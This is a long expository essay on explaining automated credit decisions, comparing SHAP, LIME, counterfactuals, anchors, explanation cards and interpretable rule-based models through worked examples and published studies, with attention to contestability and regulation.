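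| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 9 | 11.1 |
| Debts | 7 | 12.9 |
| Income | 4 | 1.5 |
| Time in job | −2 | −3.7 |

The first comparison gives exactly her SHAP values because this classifier only adds up points. It ranks the missed payment first, while the second comparison ranks her debts first. A lender could therefore follow the commentary and still choose which reason comes first.

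The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. Default LIME ranks this applicant's features in the same order as the first comparison, but it would fail that test for the applicant earning £72,100, because both comparisons count her income slightly against her and LIME counts it strongly in her favour.

American regulators have recently sent mixed signals about AI in lending. In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, said banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman*, 2026). In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework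 for reviewing AI.

Attributions would not settle the Federal Reserve's concern, because they might show that rental history counted against an applicant but not whether it was standing in for race or another protected characteristic. The applicant may find it easier to check the record itself. As PYMNTS notes, if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it.

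### Understanding, changing and contesting

In their 2017 paper on counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues gave three uses for an explanation: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a different result in future. Researchers call the last use recourse. An explanation that helps with one use may not help with another.

To understand why she was refused a loan, the applicant needs to know that her debts and missed payment took her over the limit. She might also want to know that an income of £80,000 would be enough to get a loan in future. But if the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, the income figure won't help her discover the mistake.

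Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as looking forward and contesting as looking back. Somebody seeking recourse accepts a bank's decision and tries to meet its conditions, while somebody contesting the decision thinks the bank made a mistake. They often need different facts, since recourse requires features a person can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns features she can't easily change, such as race or age.

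### Evidence that something nearby is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME, anchors and counterfactuals are of limited value for contesting a decision. They distinguish four kinds of error, described here for a refused loan:

- **Normatively contestable:** the applicant would in fact have repaid the loan.
- **Epistemically contestable:** her true probability of repaying, given the features that the bank considers, is high enough for a loan under the bank's own threshold.
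- **Somewhere contestable:** the bank makes the wrong decision, in the epistemic sense, for at least one possible applicant with similar features.
- **Somewhere inaccurate:** the classifier's estimated probability is wrong for at least one such applicant.

People usually spot errors by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb. A counterfactual can conflict with the expectation that similar applicants get the same decision, a LIME weight with the expectation that a higher income improves an applicant's chances, and an anchor with a belief that certain facts are a good enough reason for a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even when the rule of thumb is correct, such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby.

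The proof uses a classifier with one feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the bank lends if the classifier's estimate is above 0.5. That estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x | True probability | Estimate | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | yes |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | lend | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | lend | yes |

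The applicant at x = 0.20 may complain that somebody almost identical got a loan. The bank did treat them inconsistently, but its mistake was lending to the other person. At x = 0.60, a perfectly faithful local surrogate has a slope of −2, even though repayment becomes more likely as x rises. The classifier's probabilities are therefore wrong, but all its decisions within 0.1 of that case are correct.

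Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614 towards approval, which they interpret as a sign that asking for more helps.

The counterfactual is striking, but they chose it because it was the closest they found for any refused applicant. They also set no depth limit on the tree, which was only 68% accurate on data where approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. A bank with a better classifier might produce fewer such oddities.

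The LIME weight is weaker evidence. If the researchers kept LIME's default bins, 1,344 probably fell in the lowest quarter of amounts. A positive weight would then mean that small requests help, which is what most people would expect. Their theorem about LIME also requires the surrogate's typical error to be below about six percentage points for a weight of this size. A fully grown tree outputs almost only 0s and 1s, so a weighted sum is unlikely to fit it that closely. Querying the classifier with 1,382 is what revealed the problem.

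### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the decision itself.

Equally good classifiers can disagree about the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good versions of its loan classifier that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve an applicant. If she deserves a loan, 70 versions are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The disagreement is a good reason to review her case, but it doesn't prove that she deserves a loan.

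The second is incorrect data. If the original applicant's missed payment isn't hers, correcting the record still won't get her the loan. If her debts were only £8,000, the same correction would lower her score from 38 to 26 and get her the loan. To find out whether a mistake matters, she needs to see her record and have the bank run the classifier on the corrected version.

The third is relevant information that the classifier doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional facts would not make an ideal classifier less accurate on average. Banks usually have no classifier that can take the contract into account, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

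They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence, and that LIME-style explanations alone shouldn't count as an adequate effort to comply. Their first claim goes further than the Court did in CK's case, because the Court did not discuss training alternative classifiers or letting people query one. But the Court did say that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and a single counterfactual chosen by the bank could easily fail to do that.

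LIME's usefulness also depends on how much somebody has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues are mainly concerned with overturning decisions. A strange LIME weight would rarely be enough to overturn a decision, but it could be a sensible reason to ask somebody at the bank to check it.

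Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. That is a good reason to look beyond the explanation, but an applicant can still use the explanation to decide what to ask the bank to test.

### When counterfactuals help

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most useful for revealing discrimination. If a company rejected a candidate but would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has a strong reason to demand a review. This holds even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

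A company may have to test many combinations of changes to a candidate's characteristics to rule out discrimination. Changing only her race or only her gender might make no difference, even if changing both would get her an interview. With two yes-or-no characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with five there are 31.

Counterfactuals are a much less efficient way to find incorrect data than showing people their records, which is also simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her the ratio she would have needed, she may notice that her true ratio is already low enough, but she won't find the error if the counterfactual is about something else.

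Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the kind of decision involved. The limit is necessary because answers to many queries could reveal private information or allow somebody to copy the model. The case worker matters because people often don't know which facts to ask about. This would cost more than sending everybody an automatic counterfactual, and they don't say how much cost is reasonable.

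### Who chooses the explanation

The organisation that made the decision usually also chooses how to explain it. In *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes methods such as LIME and SHAP unsuitable when the two sides have conflicting interests. A developer looking for faults in her own classifier has good reason to choose informative settings, but a bank facing a complaint may prefer settings that make its decision look reasonable. There is often no single correct explanation to compare the bank's with.

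The invented bank could give any of three main reasons for the same refusal without making up a number:

| The bank's choice | Main reason it can give |
|---|---|
| A surrogate that matches the classifier exactly around her case | Her debts |
| Default LIME, or SHAP compared with all applicants | Her missed payment |
| The counterfactual that changes the fewest features | Her income |

The bank might prefer to mention income, because she can hardly dispute that she earns less than £80,000. If the missed payment isn't hers, mentioning only income also hides that mistake.

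With SHAP, the bank could hide the effect of the missed payment by comparing her only with other applicants who have missed one. Suppose their average score is 43, and her attributions are +7 for debts, +4 for income, −2 for time in the job and 0 for the missed payment. Added to the average, these correctly give her score of 52, and the letter could describe them accurately. She would have no way of telling that the choice of comparison group had hidden 12 points.

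Requiring every bank to use the same method and settings would prevent some of this. So would publishing the method and settings in advance, for instance on the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. But a fixed method can still be wrong about a particular classifier. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes a bank that wants to correct its mistakes, and they leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate when a bank doesn't want to.

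Letting the applicant choose the queries would give the bank less control, but only if she knows what to ask. Reassuring explanations may also make her less likely to ask at all, as the Dublin experiment on appeals suggests. A data protection authority doesn't depend on her suspicions, and the GDPR already lets it demand the information it needs from the bank. If it used this power to have the bank rerun her application without the missed payment, the hidden 12 points would show up, whatever comparison group the bank had chosen for its letter.

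## Plain-language explanations that state their limits

An organisation that explains its own decisions could also tell people what they may conclude from the explanation. In a paper first released in June 2026 and revised in October, Günther and colleagues propose doing this with an explanation card, a short text attached to each explanation. The provider examines how the classifier behaves near the case to establish guarantees about that explanation, then states them in plain language. This shifts the work of avoiding misreadings from the reader to the provider, which, unlike the reader, can query the classifier.

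### A card for a refused loan

The main example is a decision tree trained on the corrected South German Credit data. The tree rejects an applicant without savings, and a search program finds a counterfactual in which she has 100 German marks.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Advice | Open a savings account and save 100 DM |
| When the advice stays valid | She has more than 100 DM and doesn't open a current account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference |
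| What may void it | Changes in other features, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her |
| Whom else it covers | Applicants under 26.5 with no current account and less than 100 DM, who get the same refusal and the same advice |

These statements come from the tree itself. The cut-offs leading to each leaf define a box, and everybody in the box gets the same prediction, so the box around the counterfactual contains only approvals. To find similar applicants, the researchers took the box around the refused applicant and kept the part from which the same change leads to approval.

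The condition about the current account marks the edge of the box, and beyond that edge the tree may predict either approval or refusal. A reader will probably misread it as meaning that opening an account would make her lose the loan. That may well be wrong, since every kind of current account lowered the predicted risk in Binder and colleagues' model.

The card has other gaps that would matter to an applicant. It mentions age only for similar applicants, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether the advice she received will still hold after her next birthday. The advice is to save 100 DM, but the loan guarantee applies only if she saves more than that. The card also has no expiry date, although the bank could retrain its classifier before she reapplies. A bank could fix these gaps with better wording and a few more queries.

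### Three assumptions about a counterfactual

The card addresses three assumptions that Günther and colleagues expect readers to make. In the formal versions, x₀ is the refused applicant, x_C is the counterfactual, and the bank approves anyone whose score f(x) is at least t.

| Assumption | What the reader expects | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Going further than the advice also works | f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0 and every x in a set of approved cases that includes x_C |
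| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works if other features change a little | There are bounds l < x_C < u such that f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u |
| Stability around the input | Similar applicants are refused too, and the same change works for them | There are bounds l < x₀ < u such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) whenever l < x < u |

Here eⱼ is a step of one unit in feature j. The bounds apply to each feature separately and can be infinite.

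At the invented bank, where low scores are good, the refused applicant could get a loan with debts of £10,000 and no missed payment. That counterfactual isn't stable, because one more pound of debt would add 14 points, raising her score from 26 to 40. The smallest change that works is often poor advice because it puts the applicant right at the edge. If the bank suggests £9,500 instead, her debts can end up slightly higher or lower and she will still get the loan. The bank can then guarantee a loan to anyone with debts of up to £10,000 and no missed payment, since such a person scores at most 30 whatever their income or time in the job.

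Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability is enough to make a counterfactual informative, even if the classifier could be any continuous function. Monotonicity in one feature from a single counterfactual isn't enough, because it covers only a line, and a random applicant almost certainly isn't on that line. The theorem holds however small the stable region is. Even a guarantee that covers only savings between 100 and 101 DM would count as informative, so the card has to state the guarantee's range.

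Another of their cards shows how these checks can expose a limit that few readers would expect from the advice alone. A decision tree predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. The card's advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours, but the guarantee ends at a master's degree. With a doctorate, the tree might predict a low income again.

### A card for SHAP

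Günther and colleagues designed their SHAP card for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. If age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for patients of 53, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the 43-year-old ten years later. This is correct if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Otherwise, a change in age can also alter the SHAP values of the other features. For one patient, risk appeared to rise with age in the chart, but the risk predicted by the model fell.

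For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. A program varies the feature for each person while keeping everything else fixed, and two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart as the approximate effect of a feature such as age only if the lines are close together. The same model, made of 100 shallow decision trees, produced both a useful card and the misleading chart, so a provider has to check each patient separately.

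A formal version of this check measures how much a feature's SHAP value varies among patients who have the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the classifier in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if the variance is very small.

The dotted lines cover only the patients in the data, so another patient in the same region could fall outside them. The region can also be wide. In the published card, it includes men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, and few doctors would call these patients similar.

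### Evidence from readers

Günther and colleagues have not tested either card on people and leave user studies to future work. The closest evidence comes from *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), in which 252 American adults saw explanations of loan refusals by a random forest. Some saw a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. Others saw a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and an application was certain to succeed if all its values fell within the ranges.

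| | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |

Participants chose the change most likely to work, predicted the outcome of altered applications, and identified the feature that had the least room to change. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 relied on how close an application seemed to the suggested one, though the classifier may refuse a close application and approve a distant one. People who saw ranges were more likely to simply check whether each value fell inside its range.

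Part of the gap came from the choice of questions, because single values don't show how near a feature is to its limit. That is still a good reason to include ranges. But the experiment didn't test warnings about other features or descriptions of similar applicants, which make up much of the loan card. Participants understood number lines, tables and text about equally well, but they took 8.2 minutes with text and 6.0 with number lines. A card might therefore work better if it showed its ranges as number lines instead of text.

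Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why approval required particular values, especially when the advice was to borrow more. The loan card wouldn't help them, because it gives the conditions for approval but not the reasons for them.

### What a card for LIME would need

Günther and colleagues leave cards for other methods to future research, so the contents of a LIME card can only be inferred from LIME's known failures. The card would need to state how closely the surrogate fits the classifier, because Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the fit is generally imperfect even at the case being explained. It would also need to state the bandwidth, which Gaudel and colleagues found can distort the weights. The provider would have to run LIME repeatedly and report which features kept their sign and position.

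The hardest limit to state is the range of inputs over which an explanation holds. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, search for a box of feature values inside which the surrogate's prediction is guaranteed to match the classifier's. Intervals such as "income between £25,000 and £40,000" are easy to put into a letter. Misleading explanations have much smaller boxes, so the method can also expose them.

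For the applicant refused by the invented bank, default LIME would pass some of these checks. Its surrogate outputs exactly 52, as the classifier does, and with enough samples the weights hardly vary between runs. But the surrogate's R² is only about 0.38, and it is certain to match the classifier only while her debts, income and time in the job stay in their current bins. Within those bins, only the missed payment can change either model's output, and without it both output 40.

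The card could therefore present the +12 for the missed payment as reliable, but it would need to say that she shouldn't use the other three weights to predict the effect of a change. Moving any one of those features to another bin makes the surrogate wrong by 1.3 to 14.7 points.

### Anchors and their scope

Anchors already include some of what a card adds. Precision is the share of perturbed samples meeting the rule's conditions that get the same class as the original case, and coverage is the share of all perturbed samples that meet the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage that satisfies

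P( precision ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 0.95

The outer probability is there because the program estimates precision from a limited number of samples. It builds rules one condition at a time and keeps sampling until it can pass or fail a rule with high confidence.

At the invented bank, the rule "debts above £10,000, so refuse" covers half of all applicants but has a precision of only 82.5%, because most people with high incomes get a loan despite their debts. Adding "income below £80,000" raises precision to 100% but lowers coverage to 40%.

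Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people know when such a rule applies. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a classifier's output for new cases, or to answer "I don't know". For a classifier of personal incomes, students who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. Students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were always right, and took less than half as long. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on the income data, but students who saw anchors were still clearly more accurate on data about re-arrests. The groups were small, and none of the students were lay users.

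Anchors are least useful to people who only just missed a different outcome. One prediction with a probability of 0.57 needed a rule that would apply to hardly anyone else, with nine conditions including age, race and occupation. The Alan Turing Institute says that dividing features into bins can create arbitrary cut-offs, and that a strict precision requirement may leave no suitable rule. An anchor also doesn't tell an applicant what to change. Günther and colleagues suggest combining anchors with counterfactuals, so that a counterfactual gives the advice and an anchor describes where it holds.

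### Models that are readable by design

If the model is readable, as Rudin recommends, even a partial explanation can be exactly true. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses models made of if-then rules. Such a model refuses anyone who meets every condition of at least one rule. The explanation given to a refused applicant lists every condition of one rule she meets, and may add other conditions that are true of her. Anyone who meets all the listed conditions will therefore be refused.

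They tested this on three credit datasets by using the explanations to predict refusals. The false-positive rate is the share of people the model would not refuse who still match an explanation of a refusal.

| Data | Explanations from the model's rules | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 0% | 15.71% |
| Loan applications from Kaggle | 0% | 3.33% |

The zeros follow from the definition, and rules padded with random conditions also scored zero. The comparison is harsh on LIME because the researchers turned its output into if-then rules, and LIME doesn't guarantee that everyone in the same bins will get the same decision. The Kaggle test set had only 96 people, so 3.33% is at most three of them. Still, anyone who reads a LIME explanation as a rule would make the errors this test counts.

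A false-positive rate of zero also doesn't show that the explanation names the right features. Zhong and colleagues want to stop competitors from copying a model, so they add conditions that make the explanation apply to fewer people. If the model refuses everybody with an income below $5,000, the bank may write "your income is below $5,000 and you are 20 or younger". They point out that splitting the original rule by age would make this an actual rule of the model without changing any decision. That is logically correct, but a 20-year-old who received this explanation would reasonably expect a better chance at 21, when the model would still refuse them on the same income.

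### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Zhong and colleagues also compared the accuracy of their rule-based model with that of two black boxes.

| Data | Readable rules | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German credit | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Loan applications from Kaggle | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

The FICO result is the most reliable because it comes from about 2,000 test cases. The rules were up to 1.7 percentage points behind on that data. The readable model led boosted trees by one person on the Kaggle data.

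An alternative to rules is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, much as the invented bank's table adds up points. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a popular version, the explainable boosting machine, as about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a leading method based on boosted trees. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists other versions, including some that use a small neural network for each curve. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a newer system called GAMformer can estimate all the curves for a table in a single pass.

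For tabular credit data, the loss of accuracy seems small or absent, though a lender should measure it on its own data. The loss can be larger when readability means using fewer features, as in Rossberg and colleagues' medical example. Ribeiro and colleagues consider readable rules unsuitable for almost all text and image tasks, which have far too many features.

A readable model also doesn't guarantee a useful letter. A letter based on an additive model can state exactly how many points an applicant's debts contributed to her score, but to know what paying off half of them would do, she needs the rest of the curve that relates debt to points.

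### Length, secrecy and missing guarantees

The loan card is 142 words long, and 35 of those words are the advice. Günther and colleagues suggest filling in text templates automatically, so the extra text would take a bank little effort to write. If a language model wrote the card instead, the bank would have to check the conditions as carefully as the signs and values of attributions. Most of the extra work would fall on readers, and nobody has measured how many would read as far as the last paragraph.

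Establishing the guarantees requires access to the classifier. For a single decision tree, a program can read the box from the cut-offs. Random forests are harder, but the method behind VanNostrand and colleagues' ranges can handle them. For other classifiers, a bank could test 300 random cases inside a proposed box. If the classifier approves them all, the bank can be 95% confident that the classifier would refuse fewer than 1% of such cases. That would be good enough for many letters if the bank disclosed the remaining uncertainty.

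Applicants can't verify any of this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed how little applicants could learn by pooling their explanations, so a regulator who can query the classifier has to check the card. A card at least makes definite claims that the regulator can test. Günther and colleagues think cards could also help companies comply with the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. The EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and no regulator has yet endorsed cards as a way to meet them.

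Cards that help applicants also help anyone trying to copy the classifier, because they reveal where its decisions change. A bank that tells an applicant which features to work on also reveals that those features matter. Partly for this reason, Zhong and colleagues don't advise applicants on what to change.

Sometimes the bank can't give a useful guarantee, because the stable region around a counterfactual is tiny or the dotted lines on a SHAP card are far apart. Günther and colleagues show examples of both problems but don't report how often they occur. In such cases, to be honest with the applicant, the bank would have to tell her on the card not to rely on the explanation, which protects her from a false conclusion but gives her nothing to act on. It could still test a specific plan for her, such as paying off £3,000 by June. If it often has to give this warning, it should reconsider using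 that classifier for loans.
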